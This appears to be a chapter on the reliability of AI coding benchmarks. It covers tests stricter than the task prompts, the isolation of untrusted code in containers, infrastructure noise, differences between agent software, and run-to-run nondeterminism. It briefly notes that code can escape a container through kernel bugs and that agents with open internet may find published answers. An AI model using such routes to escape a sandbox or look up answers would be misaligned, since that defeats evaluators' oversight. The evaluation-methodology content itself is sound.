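These audits took many hours of expert work. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu investigated whether language models could find overly strict tests from the text alone. They asked whether every correct fix would pass if competent developers who knew the project wrote fixes from the prompt without seeing the tests or the original solution. They called the answer the Spec-Test Coverage Gap and rated it from 1 to 4. The examples in this table apply the scale to job ordering.

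| Score | What the tests check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaviour that the prompt describes | The prompt says to print `CYCLE`, and the test expects `CYCLE`. |
| 2 | That behaviour, plus what a careful reader would infer | The test also tries a cycle of five jobs. |
| 3 | One visible result where the prompt allows several | The prompt asks for "an error message", and the test expects `CYCLE`. |
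| 4 | How the author wrote the solution | The test calls a function named `find_cycle`, which the prompt never mentions. |

Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's prompt and the tests that must change from failing to passing. They list everything the tests require, mark each requirement as settled or open, and for each open one describe a reasonable fix that would fail. The task's score is the lower of the two models' scores, so a task is flagged only if both give it at least a 3.

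To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu used tasks with known answers. For overly strict tests, they used 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of Verified because all three developers thought the tests might reject valid solutions, and the 75 Pro tasks whose tests were found too narrow during the independent repair. For fair tests, they used 157 Verified tasks that all three developers had approved and that at least 90% of the leading agents had solved, with noticeably different patches. They developed the judges' instructions on 40% of these tasks and measured accuracy on the other 206.

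The judges flagged 89% of the overly strict tasks and 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 97% of the strict tasks OpenAI had excluded but 78% of those from Pro, where prompts are longer and seem to cover more of what the tests check. The second judge added little, since Claude Opus 5.5 alone also flagged 89% of the strict tasks and 4% of the fair ones. GPT-6.1 Sol alone flagged 94% of the strict tasks but also 18% of the fair ones.

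All of these are clear cases, so the accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. The four false flags may not be mistakes, because in each case both judges named a specific choice that the tests require but the prompt leaves open. For example, one test requires a particular order for a list after duplicates are removed. Most agents make the expected choice, but that doesn't show it is the only correct one.

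On the full benchmarks, the judges flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public Pro tasks (35%). Correcting the 23% for the measured error rates would lower it by one or two percentage points. The Pro figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair, so they couldn't measure false flags there.

The 30 highest-scoring public submissions to Verified, dated May 2025 to February 2026, solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The judges flagged harder tasks more often, but difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap:

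| Estimated time for a developer | Tasks | Flagged | Solved if flagged | Solved if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

### Loosening the tests and grading again

A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were correct, so Aggarwal and Hu checked 2,186 of them from 108 of the flagged tasks. Each patch had failed at least one test for the new behaviour without breaking anything that worked before. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests. It could loosen them only on points the prompt left open, and it could decline if it disagreed with the judges.

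The edited tests had to fail on the unfixed project and pass with the developers' fix. Patches that had passed the original tests also had to pass the edited ones. The model produced acceptable edits for 93 tasks and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the edited tests.

In Pylint-4661, for example, the issue specifies that the program should follow a standard for where to keep its data, and it names the folder `~/.local/share/`. The developers instead used a folder for temporary files, and their test requires that folder. All 30 submissions failed this task, but all 30 patches passed once the test accepted other locations.

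Loosening any test can let more programs pass, including wrong ones. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu took 417 failed patches from 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. They told the model that reviewers had found the tests fair, but that it must still loosen the one requirement a correct fix was most likely to miss if written differently. This let 29% of the patches pass. In another variant, they withheld the judges' findings from the model and let it decline to loosen tests in either group of tasks.

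| Tasks | What the editing model had to do | Failed patches that then passed |
|---|---|---|
| 108 flagged | Consider the judges' objections, then loosen or decline | 61% |
| 108 flagged | Look for problems itself, then loosen or decline | 49% |
| 79 not flagged | Look for problems itself, then loosen or decline | 0% |
| 79 not flagged | Loosen one requirement regardless | 29% |

Five tasks produced 96 of the 120 patches that passed in the forced control. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of these tasks. In four of the five, those patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly checked. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way, so 61% is an upper limit on the share of correct patches. The difference between 61% and 29% is better evidence that the flags are informative, but it comes from few tasks, and its 95% confidence interval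 runs from 14 to 50 percentage points.

The 0% is weaker evidence than it appears because the editing model was also one of the two judges. When it left the unflagged tests unchanged, it was partly repeating its own judgments.

If every patch that passed the loosened tests counted as a solution, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, with a median of 45 (9 percentage points). Under the forced control, the gain is only 2 to 6 tasks. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the average score of 30 leading submissions by 14.6 points, so a published score can contain large errors in both directions. Even if these errors cancel out in the average, the benchmark still credits some wrong programs and fails some correct ones.

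### Names the prompt doesn't give

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, looked for the problem with a program that lists the names, file paths and exact texts each scored test depends on. The program then classifies each one, including by whether the prompt states it and whether an agent could infer it. On held-out examples, 89.2% of its reports were right, and it found 92.9% of the cases it should have found. The program covers a narrower set of faults than the model judges do. It can find an unstated function name but isn't designed to decide whether "0-0-0" is a reasonable answer.

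Ding applied the program to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development and results from 35 published runs. In 25 of the stages, at least one test depended on a name or path that the prompt didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. Groups of files that compile together failed in 80.6% of runs if their tests had such a dependency, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one.

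Those groups might have been harder for other reasons, so Ding also ran an experiment that removed a single hidden name from the reference solution. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases. A test that refers to a missing name can stop every other test in its group from running, so an agent may get no credit for behaviour it implemented correctly.

Removing the affected tests barely changed SWE-Milestone's ranking of agents, although those tests did shift scores within individual projects and favoured agents that reproduced the names the developers chose. On Verified, 28 of the top 30 submissions would change rank if all the patches that passed the loosened tests counted. Some reordering is almost inevitable, however, because these submissions lie within 43 tasks of each other and their possible gains differ by up to 27 tasks. Scores can be wrong even when the ranking is stable,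 which matters to a company that wants to know what share of tasks an agent can do.

Ding's audit of four more benchmarks suggests that how authors build a task matters most. A third or more of the tasks had unstated dependencies when the prompts were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did when the authors had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark for finding and fixing bugs, uses language models for this screening. They check whether any reasonable fix would pass the hidden tests, and reject tests that require the exact wording of a message unless the project guarantees that wording. Four people then reviewed 50 of the final tasks. A majority approved each one, and all four approved 47.

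### Rewriting the prompt, relaxing the test or dropping the task

One sign of a faulty task is that many independently written programs fail the same test in the same way. Another is that they break nothing else. On tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, 90% of the failed patches failed only the tests for the new behaviour, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. An error about a missing name before any test has run is an especially strong sign.

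The Pro V2 team usually rewrote the prompt. If the reference solution adds behaviour that a hidden test checks, the prompt must state that behaviour without explaining how to implement it. For the vuls task, the new prompt tells the agent to drop `.app` from the folder name. No model had solved the original version, but all five systems in the comparison solved the new one. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a program from each edited prompt. The team used the edit only if that program passed.

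This takes a lot of expert time. Reviewing the flagged tasks took 23 engineers 404 hours. Every model also has to redo the task, because its old programs were written for a different prompt. Each added detail also makes the prompt less like a real request. No user would ask Django to return "0-0-0", and a prompt that specifies this no longer measures whether an agent can choose a sensible response. In 18 tasks, the team had to do the opposite and cut details that gave away part of the solution or the tests.

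Relaxing the test leaves the prompt unchanged. For django-16667, a better test would submit the huge number and check that Django rejects the date without crashing, whatever text it returns. Evaluators can run the new tests on stored programs without running the model again. However, a relaxed test may accept too much. The one for pylint-4661 accepts almost any absolute path that mentions pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, although nothing in the issue supports that path.

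The Pro V2 team refused to edit tests to fit the prompts because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Adding details to a prompt also changes what it measures. For an incidental detail such as "0-0-0", relaxing the test seems the better choice, provided that the author runs the new test on known correct and faulty programs, as for an added test. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends that both kinds of program come from independent work. If all the correct programs copied the developers' fix and returned "0-0-0", the original Django test would look fair.

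Dropping the task is the easiest repair because it needs only a new average, not new runs. It is the only reasonable choice if the test depends on how the developers wrote their code, because a prompt that explained this would give the solution away. But fewer tasks make a score less precise, and the losses fall mostly on hard tasks. Removing all the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged would leave Verified with only 19 of its 45 tasks that take a developer more than an hour. The top submissions already solved 88% of the tasks that weren't flagged, so the smaller benchmark would have less room to show further progress. Pro V2 already has almost no room left, since Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of its 642 tasks.

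Any of these repairs makes new scores incomparable with old ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score is useful even before anyone repairs a task, because it shows how much of a model's lead depends on the disputed tasks.

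## Running untrusted code under the same conditions for every model

The computer that runs the program can change the result, even when the prompt is clear and the tests are accurate. Suppose a job-ordering program takes eight seconds to process 100,000 lines of input on an idle machine. That is within the 10-second limit, but the program may exceed the limit if the harness is running thirty other programs at the same time.

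### From the model's reply to a recorded result

The basic steps are the same as in the job-ordering example, but keeping conditions equal takes more detail at each one:

1. Extract the code. A reply may contain several blocks, such as a program and an example of how to start it, so the harness needs a fixed rule for choosing one. With an agent, the harness collects the files the agent changed.
2. Build a clean environment. Each run starts from the same stored image, a snapshot of the files a program needs, with every library at a fixed version.
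3. Put the program in a sandbox, with network access only if the task needs it.
4. Set limits on time, memory, processors and disk space.
5. Run the tests, preferably in a second clean environment that receives only the submitted files.
6. Record the result and the reason for it, including error messages, running time, peak memory and any limit the program reached.

The second environment in step 5 helps even if nobody tries to cheat. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes an agent that used the version-control tool Git to set its changes aside and then restore them. In between, Python saved a compiled copy of the old code, and the tests later loaded that copy instead of the agent's fix. A fresh environment wouldn't contain that stale copy.

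Separate environments also let an evaluator correct a test and then regrade stored work. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents complete on the command line, adopted them in version 3.0. Epoch AI describes each Terminal-Bench task as a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script.

### What a container isolates

Most coding benchmarks run programs in containers, often with software called Docker. A container has its own files, processes and network connections, and the host computer can limit its memory and processor time. If a program deletes every file it can find, it normally deletes only the container's copies.

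Containers on the same machine share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a kernel bug can escape its container. Any program can also read the folders and passwords that the evaluator has made available inside its container, and it can usually reach the internet unless someone blocks the connection. Containers also compete for the same processors and disks, so they can slow each other down.

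To deal with the security problems of running large numbers of programs written by Codex, Chen and colleagues used gVisor in 2021. It puts an extra layer between a container and the host's kernel and handles most of the program's requests itself. Firewall rules blocked all network connections except those needed to control the experiment. A virtual machine is another option. Its separate kernel gives stronger isolation, but the machine usually uses more memory and takes longer to start.

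Agents are harder to cut off from the internet because they have to contact their model, often on another company's servers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* therefore opens the network during setup, restricts it to the model's address while the agent works, and reopens it for the tests, because 32 tasks download software at that point. Terminal-Bench 3.0 leaves the internet open throughout so that agents can use all their tools. This is closer to normal work, but the results depend on outside websites, and an agent may find a published answer.

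### Separating the model's failures from the setup's

A failed job-ordering run can have very different causes:

| Recorded reason | The model's failure | The setup's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The program prints `test` above `build`. | The harness cuts off long outputs, so some jobs are missing. |
| Crash | A function calls itself once per job and exceeds Python's limit on a long chain. | The image has no working copy of Python 3. |
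| Timeout | The program tries every possible order. | Other programs are slowing the machine down. |
| Infrastructure error | None | The container never starts, or the model's server doesn't answer. |

Running out of memory can be the fault of the program or the test setup. A program that stores every possible order uses too much memory, but if the memory limit is below what the reference solution needs, the setup is at fault.

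Before testing any model, the evaluator should run the reference solution and an empty solution under the planned conditions, including the same number of programs running in parallel. The reference should pass and the empty solution should fail, as they do on all 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. But a few runs can miss an occasional fault. If the setup causes one run in 20 to fail, five runs of the reference will still all pass 77% of the time. It takes 45 runs to bring that chance below 10%.

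These runs also show how much time and memory the task needs. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests used. By that rule, if the limit for the job-ordering task is 10 seconds, its reference solution should finish within 6.7 seconds. An agent may need higher limits because it also explores the project, installs packages and tries things that don't work.

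Some failures caused by the test setup look like errors in the model's code. In the original SWE-bench Pro, a testing tool sometimes started as many as 128 parallel processes for a small test file and then crashed with the message "no tests ran". Other tasks ran a whole project's tests when only a few counted, and some of these runs ran out of memory or time. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* limited the tool to four processes on several hundred tasks and ran only the relevant tests.

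Once the evaluator knows why a run failed, they need a rule for scoring it. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, drop runs lost to infrastructure faults and score runs that reach a limit like any others. This seems right, because working within the limits is part of the task. Dropping runs can still distort a score if infrastructure faults affect long, difficult attempts more often. Buchanan and colleagues removed about 27% of runs from their breakdown of failures because of infrastructure errors, so the rule can affect a lot of data.

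The alternative is to repeat the lost runs, but only if the fault had nothing to do with the program. Repeating every failed run once would raise a model's pass rate from 60% to 84%.

A run that times out can still pass, because the harness can test whatever the agent has written. On SWE-bench Pro V2, 78 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the 50-minute limit, and 65 of them passed. When Buchanan and colleagues graded timed-out runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, only 11.8% passed, and timeouts made up more than half of all failures.

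### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, even though the code hasn't changed. Suppose a job-ordering program uses a Python set to store the names of jobs that are ready to run. Python can arrange the same names differently each time it starts, so the program may print `test` before `docs` on one run and after it on the next. A test that compares the program's output with a stored copy then passes only some of the time. Tests can also be flaky because they depend on the clock, an outside website or which test ran before them.

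*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) classifies a test as flaky if it passes at least once and fails at least once over many runs on the same version of the code. Even 10,000 runs can miss a flaky test whose result rarely changes.

Whether a test is flaky can also depend on the machine. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had labelled flaky. Only 62 (45.3%) gave different results on the new hardware, and 61 never changed in 100 runs. A test could equally be stable on its author's machine and flaky on someone else's, so evaluators need to repeat the reference runs on their own equipment.

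Audits of current coding benchmarks tend to put flaky tests in broader categories, so it is hard to estimate how common they are. *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, for example, counts them with other faults in the tests and environments. Even a very low rate would matter, as with unfair tests. The median SWE-bench task has 51 tests of existing behaviour. If each failed at random once in 1,000 runs, about 5% of correct patches would fail.

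### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect of memory and processor limits on scores. The company had noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

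The difference came from how the two setups enforced the same specifications. Container software has one setting for the resources it reserves and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic set both to the value recommended for each task, so a brief rise in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed the recommended value temporarily.

Anthropic then ran one Claude model on the same tasks with the same agent software under six resource settings. The tightest enforced the recommended values strictly (1×), and the loosest had no cap. These are the three settings for which it gives the main figures:

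| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | No detectable change (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Up to 3×, extra resources prevented many crashes but barely affected the success rate. Anthropic found that most runs that crashed at 1× would have failed anyway. Beyond 3×, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented error became a success, more than 2 points of that increase would need another explanation.

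Anthropic attributes the additional gain to strategies that need a lot of resources, such as installing large packages or running tests that use a lot of memory. For example, the task bn-fit-modify requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large data-science libraries. This works under generous limits, but under tight ones they run out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. Giving every AI model the same limits can therefore favour one model's usual approach over another's.

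Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources reserved for a run and the threshold at which the run is killed. The gap should be large enough to prevent accidental crashes but small enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a threshold of three times the recommended resources. This seems a sensible compromise, but a *p*-value of 0.40 doesn't prove that the extra room has no effect, and scores across the moderate settings varied by almost 2 points.

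The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 problems, each run ten times, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models but hadn't rigorously tested other companies' models. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

### How Terminal-Bench changed

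The benchmark has had five main versions. The dates and task counts come from Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, where 4.0 is the latest.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder, more carefully selected tasks |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | Repairs to 28 tasks |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New task set |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | New resource limits, 8 tasks removed |

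People and language models had reviewed version 2.0 before its release, but within months users had reported more than 50 possible faults. Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. The instructions and tests were inconsistent in 16 tasks, eight had unsuitable resources or other environment problems, and 12 were affected by environment drift, meaning something outside the task had changed since its release. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

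Drift happens because a fixed image doesn't hold constant everything a task uses. A task may download a package that later changes, or read a website that later moves. The makers had already dropped a version 1.0 task that involved downloading a YouTube video because, Snorkel AI explains, YouTube's bot protections kept changing. The best repair is to remove the outside dependency. If that isn't possible, the author can store or specify an exact version.

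Buchanan and colleagues found that cheaper models reading the tasks often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. Rerunning the reference solution was more reliable, since drift had broken the solution or its grading in every affected task. Drift can also let wrong answers pass. In overfull-hbox, a broken build left the tests without the correct output to compare against. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

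Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that most of the 19 combinations of model and agent software scored higher in version 2.1. The largest gain it reports is 12.1 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. No combination moved more than three places in the ranking, and the rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.958.

Repairs to five tasks whose tests had rejected valid solutions accounted for 62.7% of the total change in pass rates, more than the repairs for drift or tight limits. On one of these tasks, polyglot-c-py, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%. The two weakest combinations lost points overall, probably because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard and these agents rarely solved hard tasks.

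For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than they expected agents to need, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. This makes the score a better measure of whether an agent can do the work, but it no longer reflects speed much, so time and cost have to be reported separately. For their leaderboard results, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the units in which models process text) and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

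Evaluators can now tell from the version number whether old results still hold. When the first number changes, for example because of a new prompt or resource limit, the agents must run again. If only the second changes, evaluators can run the new tests on stored work. If only the third changes, the old results remain valid.

### The same model in different agents

A model's score also depends on the agent software, which gives the model tools and instructions and shortens the conversation when it grows too long. Many papers call this software a harness or scaffold, but it is separate from the harness that runs the evaluation.

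Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, both compare companies' own agents with Terminus 2, which gives every model just a command line:

| Model | Benchmark | Company's own agent | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
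| Gemini 3 Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-bench Pro | 50.7% | 38.3% |

Speed is one reason for such gaps. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with OpenAI's Codex software than with Terminus 2. When they multiplied the time limits by 32, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus 2 could do most of the same tasks but needed more time.

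Speed may not explain the gaps on SWE-bench Pro, where CAIS allowed each agent 100 minutes per task. Training may also make a model work better with a particular agent. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one agent's records lost up to 29 points when run with another agent.

Liu and Han tested seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified to see whether changing the agent software affects results more than running it again. On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of results changed, both when they switched the software and when they repeated a run with nothing changed. Switching the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 447 tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

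The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on the larger set. In 34 of its runs, the model's last reply reached the length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set. A test with one model therefore can't show which agent software is best in general.

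Other work from late 2026 is consistent with this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports differences between agents of 0.9 and 1.7 points for two models, but 7.5 points for a third. On everyday computer tasks, *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) reports average scores of 42.9% to 45.2% across five agents. Cost can vary much more than the score. For GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that the most expensive agent software cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved.

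An evaluator can give every model the same agent software or use each company's own. Using the same software removes one difference between the models, but it may suit some of them better than others. Using each company's own is closer to what customers use, but the score then measures the model and software together. Publishing both results is best if the budget allows. Either way, the software has to start. Two of the three agents in the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* comparison failed to install on some of the images, so the team added the missing system packages and used the same repaired images for all three.

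Others can repeat a comparison only if they know the conditions. CAIS publishes its allowance of 8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task, and its time limits for building the environment, running the agent and running the tests. Evaluators should also publish the versions of the images and agent software, the network rules, the memory level at which the system kills a container, and the number of runs that share a machine.

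## Repeated runs: why results vary and how to score them

Suppose a harness sends the job-ordering prompt to one model ten times and seven of the ten programs pass. The prompt, tests and machine settings are the same each time, but the programs differ. A benchmark that ran the task only once would record a pass or a fail, and neither result would describe the model well.

### Sampling and temperature

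A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The model then calculates new probabilities from the text so far, including the token just picked.

A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability $p_i$ to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

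$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

An early pick can determine the rest of the program. In the job-ordering task, a model that begins with `from collections import deque` will probably keep a queue of jobs that are ready to run. If it begins with a function called `visit`, it will probably write a program that follows each chain of pairs to its end, which may crash on a long chain.

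In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent each of 829 problems to GPT-3.5 five times to measure how much the resulting programs differ. They ran each problem's five programs on its tests and compared the outputs. The table shows the share of problems for which no test produced the same output from all five programs.

| Benchmark | Problems | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
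|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS (sample) | 500 | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 47.6% | 18.3% |

For 39.6% of the HumanEval problems at temperature 1, at least one program passed every test and at least one passed none. These measures are harsh because one program that crashes at the start can put a problem in either group. On average, any two of the five programs for a HumanEval problem gave the same output on 67% of tests. Some contest problems also accept several outputs, so a different output isn't always a mistake. The model is old, but the finding mattered at the time because only 21% of the 76 code-generation papers that Ouyang and colleagues read allowed for this variation.

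Code that varies between runs can still behave the same way. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 different versions of the code in each experiment at temperature 0. All of them were correct, and they differed only in things like variable names and comments.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

The same prompt often produces different text on different runs, even at temperature 0, where there is no random pick. Part of the reason is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of the additions can change the total. Python calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 disappears when it is added to such a large number, but it calculates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave an example in which adding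 the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

Rounding alone can't explain the variation, since a computer that added the same numbers in the same order would always get the same total. Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the calculations behind a model's next token usually don't divide a sum among a graphics chip's cores and add the partial results in whatever order the cores finish, which had been a common explanation for the variation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result every time.

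The company traced the variation mainly to batching. A server processes requests from different users together in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is more probable.

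Thinking Machines tested how often this happens by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company replaced the calculation routines with ones that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new routines, which the company had put little effort into speeding up, were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, compared with 26 seconds for the original routines.

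Hardware can also affect results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, with the model always outputting the most probable token. Accuracy varied across the combinations when the model used a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all with a 32-bit format, which rounds much less.

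An older result from Ouyang and colleagues fits the batching explanation. On CodeContests at temperature 0, five programs from one request were almost always identical, but five programs from separate requests agreed on only 37% of test outputs on average. The server probably processed the answers to a single request together. An evaluator should therefore send a separate request for each run, because programs from the same request may be copies of each other.

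Fixing the order of the additions makes a result repeatable, which helps in finding bugs, but it doesn't make one run more representative. A model that would solve a task 70% of the time across slightly different conditions would then pass every time or fail every time, and the evaluator couldn't tell that the result was partly luck.

Some sources of variation are outside the evaluator's control. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) points out that a company hosting a model can change its software or how it routes requests at any time, even if the model's name stays the same. Evaluators who use hosted models should alternate between the models they are comparing, so that a change halfway through affects all of them.

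### How one token changes an agent's run

Agents take many steps, and each depends on everything before it, including the output of earlier commands. A small change in wording can lead to a different command, which returns different information and leads to a different next step.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) compare two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on a task from SWE-bench Verified. The task, django-9296, is to let programmers loop directly over Django's `Paginator`, which divides long lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one run began a plan to search for the `Paginator` class, and the other a plan to check Django's source code. The first run then searched a single file, while the second searched a whole folder and studied the code more carefully. The first run failed because it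 put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, while the second solved the task.

One pair of runs can't show that the wording at token 94 caused the failure, since the runs could have diverged later for other reasons. But runs typically diverge early. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median pair first differed at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs to vary more on longer tasks, because small differences have more time to grow, but they didn't test this.

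### How far a benchmark score moves

These differences partly cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a lucky pass on one task offsets an unlucky failure on another. To measure what remains, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models on all 500 Verified tasks with two kinds of agent software and at two temperatures, the recommended one and 0. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between the ten repetitions, both in percentage points.

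| Model | Agent software | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

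The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at temperature 0, for example, scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. This gap grows with the number of runs, so it overstates how far apart two scores usually are. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the benchmark differ by 1.7 points on average, so a reported improvement of 2 points is still doubtful if each model was run only once.

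Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation for any of the six combinations of model and software. Some standard deviations were higher than at the recommended temperature, but ten repetitions are too few to show a real increase. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one kind of software and 15 with the other, while Devstral-2's scores barely moved. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for consistency may therefore measure a worse agent than the one people use, without getting more consistent scores.

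### Deriving pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

With several runs per task, an evaluator can measure how often the model succeeds (pass@1), whether it succeeds at least once in k runs (pass@k), or whether it succeeds in all k runs (pass^k).

If a model attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate of pass@1 for that task is $c/n$. For example, seven successes in ten runs give an estimate of 0.70.

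For pass@k, imagine choosing $k$ of the $n$ runs at random. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible choices, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures. Every other choice contains at least one success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

For pass^k, all $k$ chosen runs have to be successes, and there are $\binom{c}{k}$ ways to choose them:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

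There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten job-ordering runs. Only one consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 0.992. Thirty-five consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.292. The benchmark's score on each metric is the average over all its tasks.

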